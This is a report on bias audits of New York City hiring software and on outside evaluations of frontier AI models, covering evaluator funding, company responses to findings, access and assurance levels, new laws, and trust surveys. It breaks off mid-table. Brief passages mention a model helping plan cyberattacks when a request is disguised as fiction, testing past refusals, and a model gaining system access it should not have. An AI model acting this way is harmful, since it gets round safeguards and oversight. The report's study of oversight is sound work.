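The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a tool's score a weight of 50 per cent, the interview 30 per cent and the CV 20 per cent. It would not apply if the employer gave the score and the interview 40 per cent each and never let the score overrule a person.

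DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, sets out three main duties for an employer that uses a covered tool:

- It must have an independent auditor carry out a bias audit of the tool every year.
- It must publish a summary of the results, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the number whose group is unknown.
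- It must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days before using the tool, that it will do so and what the tool assesses.

The auditor must not work for the employer or the software company, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop or use the tool. But the employer hires the auditor without needing the city's approval. The auditor doesn't need access to the software, only a table of past applicants with their sex, race and results.

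The audit required by Local Law 144 only has to cover sex, race and ethnicity. In 2023 a company settled a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. The law would not have required an auditor to check that software for age bias.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 450 of 1,000 in another, the rates are 0.30 and 0.45, and the first group's impact ratio is 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67.

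US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls this four-fifths guideline "merely a rule of thumb". To meet it, the tool in the example would have had to select 360 people from the first group.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the employer could publish the ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool unchanged. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's own anti-discrimination laws.

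The ratio is unreliable for small groups. Suppose the first group has only 20 applicants and the other still has 450 of 1,000 selected. If the tool selects nine of the 20, the ratio is 1, but if it selects seven, the ratio falls to 0.78. A tool that gave every applicant the same 45 per cent chance would select seven or fewer of the 20 about a quarter of the time, and so appear biased. A tool that gave the small group only a 30 per cent chance would still meet the guideline about 23 per cent of the time, by selecting eight or more.

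The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This removes some meaningless ratios, but a ratio's reliability depends more on the number of people in the group than on their share of the data. In a data set of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is enough to estimate the ratio to within about 0.05. Wright and colleagues found that audits omitted 20 per cent of ratios under this rule, mostly those for indigenous groups.

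For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers often use a much higher cut-off. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The two groups' rates are equal, so the audit gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, the selection rates are 14 per cent for men and 6 per cent for women. The ratio for interviews is then 0.43, but the published audit would still show a ratio of 1.

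Even a well-measured ratio doesn't show whether a tool picks people who can do the job. The ratio is also only one of several measures of fairness, and a tool usually can't satisfy them all at once.

### How many employers published an audit

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits and notices as a job applicant might. The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit report.

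The 95 per cent of employers for which the students found no audit report may not all have broken the law. Some may not use such software, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover how they use it. Some may have published a report where the students didn't find it. Others may be breaking the law, either because they don't know about it or because they have an audit that they prefer not to publish. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

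The compliance rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers use tools that the law covers. The 18 reports would mean 60 per cent compliance if 30 employers used them, but only 6 per cent if 300 did. The 18 may also include employers that the law doesn't cover, since one published its audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was exempt.

The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This is some evidence that the law changed that employer's behaviour, although nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software treated applicants more fairly.

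Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below the guideline of 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, possibly most, fall short of that guideline, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer removed its report, which contained ratios below 0.8, before the students began their search.

Employers have a financial reason to hide bad results, so the published audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A federal discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.67 could become evidence in it.

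Applicants were supposed to use the audits to decide where to apply. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report, often without success. None of the reports explained the results well enough to help an applicant decide.

### What the published audits contained

New York City keeps no public collection of the audits, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

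| What the researchers found | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| No date on which the employer began using the tool, although the law requires one | 86% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No job or position named | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |

A ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the law compares each group with the one with the highest selection rate. Auditors apparently disagreed about which groups they could use for the comparison.

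The last figure can be consistent with the earlier finding that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, because that study counted ratios and this one counts audits. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations of the two. In each comparison, the most-selected group has a ratio of 1 by definition. If each of the other 20 ratios independently had a 3 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, about 46 per cent of audits would contain at least one ratio below that level.

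The low ratios therefore do not show that half of the tools discriminate. Some probably reflect chance in small groups. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Gerchick and colleagues looked at each set of comparisons separately. In 41 per cent of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The other 59 per cent showed no clear pattern.

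Missing information makes high ratios just as hard to interpret. Applicants don't have to disclose their race or sex, and in some audits far more had withheld it than had given it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If the tool selected s of the a known applicants in that group, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

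s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x)

Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 applicants known to be in one group and 450 of 1,000 known to be in the most-selected group. The published ratio is 0.89. If another 500 applicants whose group is unknown all belong to the first group, that group's selection rate could be anywhere from 400/1,500 to 900/1,500, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.33.

By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios for which the researchers had the necessary figures could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

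Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real records, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, and random scores will show little or no bias however unfair the tool is.

Other reports pooled data from several employers. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington published on HireVue's hiring software seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooling gives auditors more data, but employers use different cut-offs, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report.

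The audits therefore can't show whether a particular employer discriminates or whether the law has reduced discrimination. Only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a 2024 report. Some of the new reports seemed to cover the same period as the old ones, and without version numbers it was hard to tell whether a company had changed its tool.

Some audits could still lead applicants to trust a tool without good reason. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this auditor in which a tool had failed.

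### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the Comptroller's December 2025 report (Audit Report 2024-N-6) concluded that DCWP had not set up an effective system.

DCWP mostly waited for complaints. It received only two about hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), a local news report produced with the help of AI. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, with test complaints. Three-quarters of these calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the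 law, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

Fixing the phone line would not make complaints a good way to find violations. Applicants usually learn that an employer uses such software from the notice the law requires. An employer that sends no notice breaks the law, but its applicants are unlikely to know they have anything to complain about.

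DCWP also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. One company could account for several of the 17, and nobody has established that any of them was a violation. Still, the difference suggests that DCWP's review was superficial.

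The 32 companies that DCWP reviewed came from lists of employers that had already published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore could not have found an employer that used a covered tool without an audit.

A lack of expertise and money is part of the explanation. Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then led DCWP, told the city council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's technology office could have helped, but the Comptroller found that DCWP had rarely asked it to.

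DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it had done little to look for them. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to handle complaints better, check audits more thoroughly and monitor whether employers renew them each year. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

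Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP commissioner in 2026, and the city has given the department more money, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and tells companies to inventory their hiring tools. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office within DCWP, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). The office would run a complaints portal and recommend enforcement but could not impose penalties.

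### Other laws on hiring software

Some newer US laws regulate hiring software without requiring an audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that discriminates, even unintentionally, and from using postcodes as a proxy for characteristics such as race. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires employers to tell applicants about the software, and lets courts consider whether an employer tested it for bias. The Washington Legal Foundation advises employers to test their tools even where no law requires an audit. These laws give employers a reason to test for bias, but the public may never see the results.

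The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It places most of the duties on the developer, who must manage the system's risks, examine its data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. If the system doesn't meet the requirements, the developer must correct or withdraw it, whereas New York's law doesn't require any correction. But the developer of a hiring system assesses its own compliance, without an outside auditor, and doesn't have to publish selection rates for each group.

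These duties were originally due to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Even on the original timetable, they would have applied for only four months by December 2026, too little time to tell whether they work better than New York's.

### What a duty to audit needs

Regulators need to know who has to produce an audit. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. With both changes, an employer using a tool without a registered audit would clearly be breaking the law, and an agency could look for these employers without waiting for a complaint.

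The law also has to make publishing a bad result less risky than hiding it. One option is a safe harbour, which would protect employers from some legal liability for what they disclose. This would encourage honesty, but it could also deprive rejected applicants of evidence they need in court. Protecting only employers that fix the fault by a set deadline would reduce that problem.

A pass mark of 0.8 would give employers a reason to improve their tools, but it would also encourage them to choose whichever data gave the best result, and the ratio is too unstable in small groups to justify an automatic ban. A better rule might require an employer with a low ratio to investigate the cause, report what it changed and test the tool again on new applicants.

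Auditors are more likely to report bad results if their income doesn't depend on the company they audit. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and others on pollution audits in India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. A city could use the same arrangement for audits of hiring software, although hiring software is harder to measure than pollution.

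Better data would also help, and some of it would take almost no work to collect. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report how often a tool selects applicants whose race or sex is unknown. In the earlier example, 500 such applicants meant that the true ratio could be as low as 0.59. If the auditor reported that the tool had selected 210 of them, the lowest possible ratio would rise to 0.69, with the other group's selection rate unchanged. The employer already has this number because it knows whom the tool selected.

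## Who evaluates frontier models, and whether companies act on the findings

New York City employers must hire an auditor if they use hiring software that the law covers. But developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have mostly decided for themselves whether outsiders examine their models, for how long and on what terms. Several groups of researchers reviewed published records and found that developers run most of the tests themselves and seldom say publicly what they did about faults that outsiders reported.

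### The evaluators and their funders

When a company releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model and the tests it went through. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, identifies who ran each evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and who funded the evaluators. Developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card.

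The same outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to assess. Much of the evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. It is more concentrated than it would be if funders chose at random, though this is a weak test because nobody expects them to. With funding this concentrated, one funder's change of mind could close or redirect several evaluators at once.

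These figures depend on what developers, evaluators and funders disclose. A developer chooses which evaluations to cite, and a test that took an afternoon counts as much as one that took a month. Outsiders also test models after release, and the developer does not have to mention their results in the model card.

METR, a nonprofit that tests how much models can do without human help, works with developers on some evaluations but not others. Its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks its 2026 reports on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as partnerships with the developer, and a 2025 report on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. A partnership can give METR access before release, but the company can withdraw that access.

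Evaluators can also depend on people other than developers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that evaluators have an incentive to look for dramatic new capabilities because such findings are popular with the media, with founders and on social media. He also objects that some organisations both sell evaluations and campaign for rules that would make companies buy them. He proposes that separate for-profit firms do the testing, and that governments and civil society groups with no stake in the industry commission it.

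The US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A centre in that position might be independent of the companies but not of politicians who want a model released or held back.

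### What companies did about 211 adverse findings

Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper on black-box access, and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies act on outside evaluators' findings. The Belfer Center published their study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in November 2026. It covers reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026.

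| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 |

A finding counted as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and revealed what might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Using these frameworks makes it harder for companies to dismiss a finding as trivial. But the frameworks mostly deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so a report that a chatbot gave worse financial advice to women would probably not have counted.

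A response counted as adequate only if the company had taken a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and had publicly documented that step and explicitly attributed it to the findings.

For example, an evaluator might report in March that a model will help plan a cyberattack if the request is disguised as fiction, and the company might release a version in May that refuses. If the company writes that it added a filter because of the evaluator's report, the finding counts as having a response. If it writes only that the new version is safer, the finding counts among the 154 without a response, even though the company may have fixed the reported fault.

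The study's main result is that 154 of the 179 significant findings, or 86 per cent, had no adequate public response. Companies could have ignored a much smaller share, because they may have dealt with some findings privately. If they did so for half of the 154, they acted on 102 findings in total, or 57 per cent. To have acted on 90 per cent, they would need to have dealt privately with about 136. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual number, and the researchers conclude only that public evidence of consistent responses is limited.

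Companies may keep quiet about a repair because describing it can help attackers look for a way around it, and because admitting that an outsider found a fault may be embarrassing or create legal risk. Some companies may also have needed more time, since they had at most about three and a half months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study appeared.

The Belfer Center study records what companies said, so the 25 documented responses do not prove that the problems were fixed either. A company can announce a safeguard that does not work, and outsiders can find out only by repeating the test, as Raji and Buolamwini did when they measured how far error rates had fallen in the face-labelling products.

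Undisclosed repairs may still protect users, but they do little for warranted trust. A bank choosing between two chatbots can't tell a company that fixes faults quietly from one that doesn't fix them. Other developers also lose the chance to check their own models for the same fault.

Governments rarely acted on the findings. The researchers documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 per cent), and only one case involved binding action. They also compared evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They want AI to have similar formal arrangements for giving evaluators access, responding to findings, fixing faults, checking the fixes and following up.

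Casper also contributed to two January 2026 papers that propose deeper access and more rigorous audits, so he was not neutral about what the record would show. But the study's counting rules are public enough to dispute, and a company that thinks the figure is unfair can easily lower it by publishing what it did.

### What outside evaluators get to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. Evaluators often get little of any of these. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

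A clean result is stronger evidence when evaluators have had more time to test. If a limit on queries allows an evaluator to run 3,000 independent tests in a week and the model never fails, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. Four weeks without a failure would lower that bound to about 1 in 4,000. Evaluators also need time to design tests for the particular model and to rerun those that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues found time frames ranging from no access before release to more than 20 working days.

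Their paper proposes three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they are told | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it and read its outputs | Little | A minor update, or a new model that poses low risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word | A substantial amount | A significant jump in capability |
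| AL3 | Examine all its internal activity and retrain it | Comprehensive information | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Even at the lowest level of access, a company can give evaluators more than the public gets by switching off its filters or supplying a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators can then find out what the model could do if someone got past its refusals. A test of the public product would not separate inability from refusal, and neither do WMDP's multiple-choice questions. Retraining, which requires AL3, goes further and can reveal hidden abilities.

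Seeing a company's own test results helps outside evaluators look for gaps in its testing. If the company used only English prompts to test whether its model helps with cyberattacks, evaluators who know this can start with other languages. Otherwise, they may spend most of their time repeating the company's work.

Giving evaluators more access also creates risks. An evaluator who studies a company's filters learns how to get past them, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Access to a model's word probabilities can reveal its size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks with controls that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and rooms where visitors read documents on site.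 That is plausible, though company staff would have to set up these controls in the busy weeks before a release.

The levels are partly an attempt to interpret the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define that concretely. Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to three standards in the code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. This matching is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

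Permission to publish matters as much as access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside evaluators of OpenAI's GPT-5 received early versions and final candidates under a confidentiality agreement. They needed OpenAI's approval to publish what they learned from this pre-release access, and OpenAI could ask for redactions. After release, they could publish without approval if they ran their tests independently on the public version. METR published its full report. But an evaluator who found a fault only in the version without filters could not repeat that test on the public version, so publishing the most sensitive findings still depends on the company's consent.

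Researchers without an agreement with the company have less protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that few companies actively protect such research, and proposes safe harbours for people who test models in good faith.

Access also doesn't guarantee useful evidence, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. The AI auditors in AuditBench often had a good clue but failed to follow it up. Readers also lack useful evidence when a report omits what the evaluator saw. *Audit Cards* (2025) attributes such omissions to a lack of reporting standards and proposes a standard summary to accompany every audit.

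### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose replacing current outside assessments with audits that use confidential information and follow standard terms. Most assessments now use public information and products. When companies share more, they negotiate each contract separately and can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes.

These audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. An auditor who tests only released products would miss the harm a model can do before release, for instance if staff use it internally and it gains access to systems it should not.

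The proposal's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rank audits by how much a reader has to take on trust. They are separate from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, which describe what an evaluator receives.

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor examines a particular system over a limited period and relies heavily on information from the company.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word, and looks at risks across the company.
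- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4, monitoring is continuous and the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

If a company claims that it filters every request for help with biological weapons, an AAL-1 auditor might send such requests to a copy of the system that the company provides and count how many get through. An AAL-2 auditor might also read deployment records and interview engineers, and discover that some business customers use a version without the filter. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be able to detect whether the company had forged the records. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually help with this, but Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

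The levels would help readers avoid the common mistake of trusting a weak audit too much. "An independent auditor found no significant problems" could describe a week of queries or a year of inspections, and without a level, a customer may not be able to tell which. The levels measure how thorough an audit was, not how safe the company is, so a careless company could receive a bad report at AAL-2 while a careful one has only been audited at AAL-1.

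The proposal would also let companies correct factual errors before publication, but not change the conclusions. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while the public might see a summary or a redacted version. This protects trade secrets, but outsiders could still have trouble checking whether the company fixed the problems the auditor found.

Nobody has yet tested whether audits at these levels would find more faults or lead to more repairs. Higher levels cost more. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably get more work if companies adopted the plan. Not every contributor endorses every part of the plan.

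### When the audited company pays

Supporters of AI audits often compare them to financial audits, in which accountants inspect a company's confidential records and publish an opinion that investors can use. Companies already show sensitive records to accountants, potential buyers and hired security testers, so confidentiality is a weak reason to deny AI auditors any access.

The comparison with financial auditing is less reassuring on independence, because the audited company usually pays the auditor. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI audits, argues in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that auditors have a strong reason to protect their reputations. Its example is the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after fraud came out at its client Enron, an energy company. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Arthur Andersen from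 approving Enron's accounts.

Concern for its reputation may not be enough to make an evaluator report a serious fault. Suppose it earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to lose the contract if it reports the fault. If it leaves the fault out, it has a 5 per cent chance of being found out and losing $20 million in other work. Its expected loss from leaving the fault out is $1 million, half of what it would lose by reporting it. A large enough penalty or chance of detection would make reporting the better financial choice, as would a fee that did not depend on keeping the client happy.

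After Enron, the United States set up a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and barred those auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. AI evaluators have no such inspector. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that people wait before moving between companies and auditors, and that standard terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, such as from a central fund, which made pollution auditors in India more truthful.

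Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. The conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. These rules could prevent the crudest conflicts, but an evaluator paid a fixed fee still hopes to be hired again the next year.

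### Laws and commitments in December 2026

US states have gone further than the federal government in writing outside assessment into law, and they have taken different approaches.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets frontier developers design their own risk management, requires them to disclose evidence about it, and gives government bodies a role in verifying their claims. Large developers must say how they use outside evaluators but do not have to hire any. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy and reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

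According to the Transparency Coalition, Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year. It also sets rules on what auditors can see, how long companies keep the results and what they publish. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it annually, which gives auditors a standard to check them against. New York City's hiring rule also requires a yearly audit, but SB 315 applies to a handful of well-known companies, which will find it much harder to claim that they aren't covered.

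Two other states are working on rules for who may audit AI systems. In 2026 California passed SB 813, which directs a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 tells a state commission to study licensing auditors and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on some of these bills, is enthusiastic about the results. A register could keep out incompetent auditors, but a broad reading of the ban on unregistered audits might also discourage academics and journalists from testing products without permission.

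At the federal level, Congress has proposals to consider, some of which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* reviews, but outside assessment remains voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

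1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour in training and in use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

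The accord therefore mentions repair twice, whereas New York City's hiring law never mentions it. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The text also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

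In early December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish. Oddly, the auditors may start work a month before the companies must have the standards that the auditors are supposed to check.

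Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord because it does not specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the gap she describes is real. The accord's auditors also report to the board committee. If only the committee sees their findings, researchers cannot repeat the Belfer Center's count for them.

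The government's own testing is even less open. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, writes that almost nobody knows what is in the framework officials use to evaluate frontier models before release. After the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them, the government released 132 pages, which Marcus says reveal the framework only "very partly". Secrecy can make the tests harder for developers to prepare for, but it also prevents the public from judging whether the tests are good or whether a company acted on the results.

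### Do outside evaluations improve releases?

Developers say they act on the findings of outside evaluations. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls these evaluations critical to safety because they provide additional evidence about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include the largest developers, says outside evaluators can confirm a company's claims and contribute methods and expertise the company lacks. The Forum recommends outside evaluations "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the developer. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI and Anthropic documents as evidence that outside results help companies improve their safeguards.

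The size of this benefit is hard to judge because most of the evidence comes from the companies. The Belfer Center's 25 responses suggest that there is some benefit. An evaluator could provide stronger evidence by running the same tests before and after a change, and by learning whether the company's own testers had already found the fault. If they had, the outside test may have added pressure to fix it but no new information.

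Some critics accept that outside evaluation can help but doubt its current form. Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators in 2026, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports widespread questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits but finds that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect companies more than it protects people.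 For example, a company accused of discrimination might point to a favourable audit that covered only cyberattacks.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects to the whole arrangement. It argues that evaluators reverse the burden of proof, because they let a company carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. It says the company should first have to show that its system is safe, as a drug company must before selling a drug. The essay notes that the UK's AI Security Institute says its own evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. The statistics of rare failures support this objection. An outsider with a week and a few thousand queries can't rule out a fault that appears once in 100,000 uses, so under the present arrangement the risks that are hardest to test for are the most likely to get through.

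Even if companies had to prove that their models were safe, they would still need evaluators to check their case. METR has done something like this in 2026 by reviewing developers' own risk assessments as well as testing their models. The company explains why it believes the risk is acceptable, and the reviewer looks for weak assumptions and missing evidence. This gives the company more of the work of showing that its model is safe, but it can still release the model if the reviewer is not convinced, unless a law or contract prevents it.

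## Surveys of public trust and of people who audit AI

Outside evaluations can affect public trust only if people hear about them and believe them. Surveys record how much people say they trust AI and what they think would change their minds. They do not measure how AI systems behave, so a rise in trust would not be evidence that audits, benchmarks or explanations had improved that behaviour.

### How much people say they trust AI

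The largest recent survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025). It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Forty-six per cent of respondents were at least somewhat willing to trust AI, for instance by relying on its output or giving it personal information, while 35 per cent were unwilling and 19 per cent were neither.

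Willingness varied widely between countries, from 79 per cent in Nigeria to 25 per cent in Finland. More people agreed that AI systems are accurate and helpful (65 per cent) than that they are safe and ethically sound (52 per cent).

Gillespie and colleagues compared the answers in 17 countries with those from 2022. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 per cent, and the share worried about it rose from 49 to 62 per cent. Trust fell even though AI systems became much more capable over those two years. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so many people may have had quite different products in mind the second time. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people became more realistic as they met the systems' mistakes. This is plausible, but a survey can't show whether a loss of trust is reasonable.

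### How the question changes the answer

Three recent US polls asked about trust in AI or in the information it provides, and got quite different results.

| Poll | Answers counted as trust | Share |
|---|---|---|
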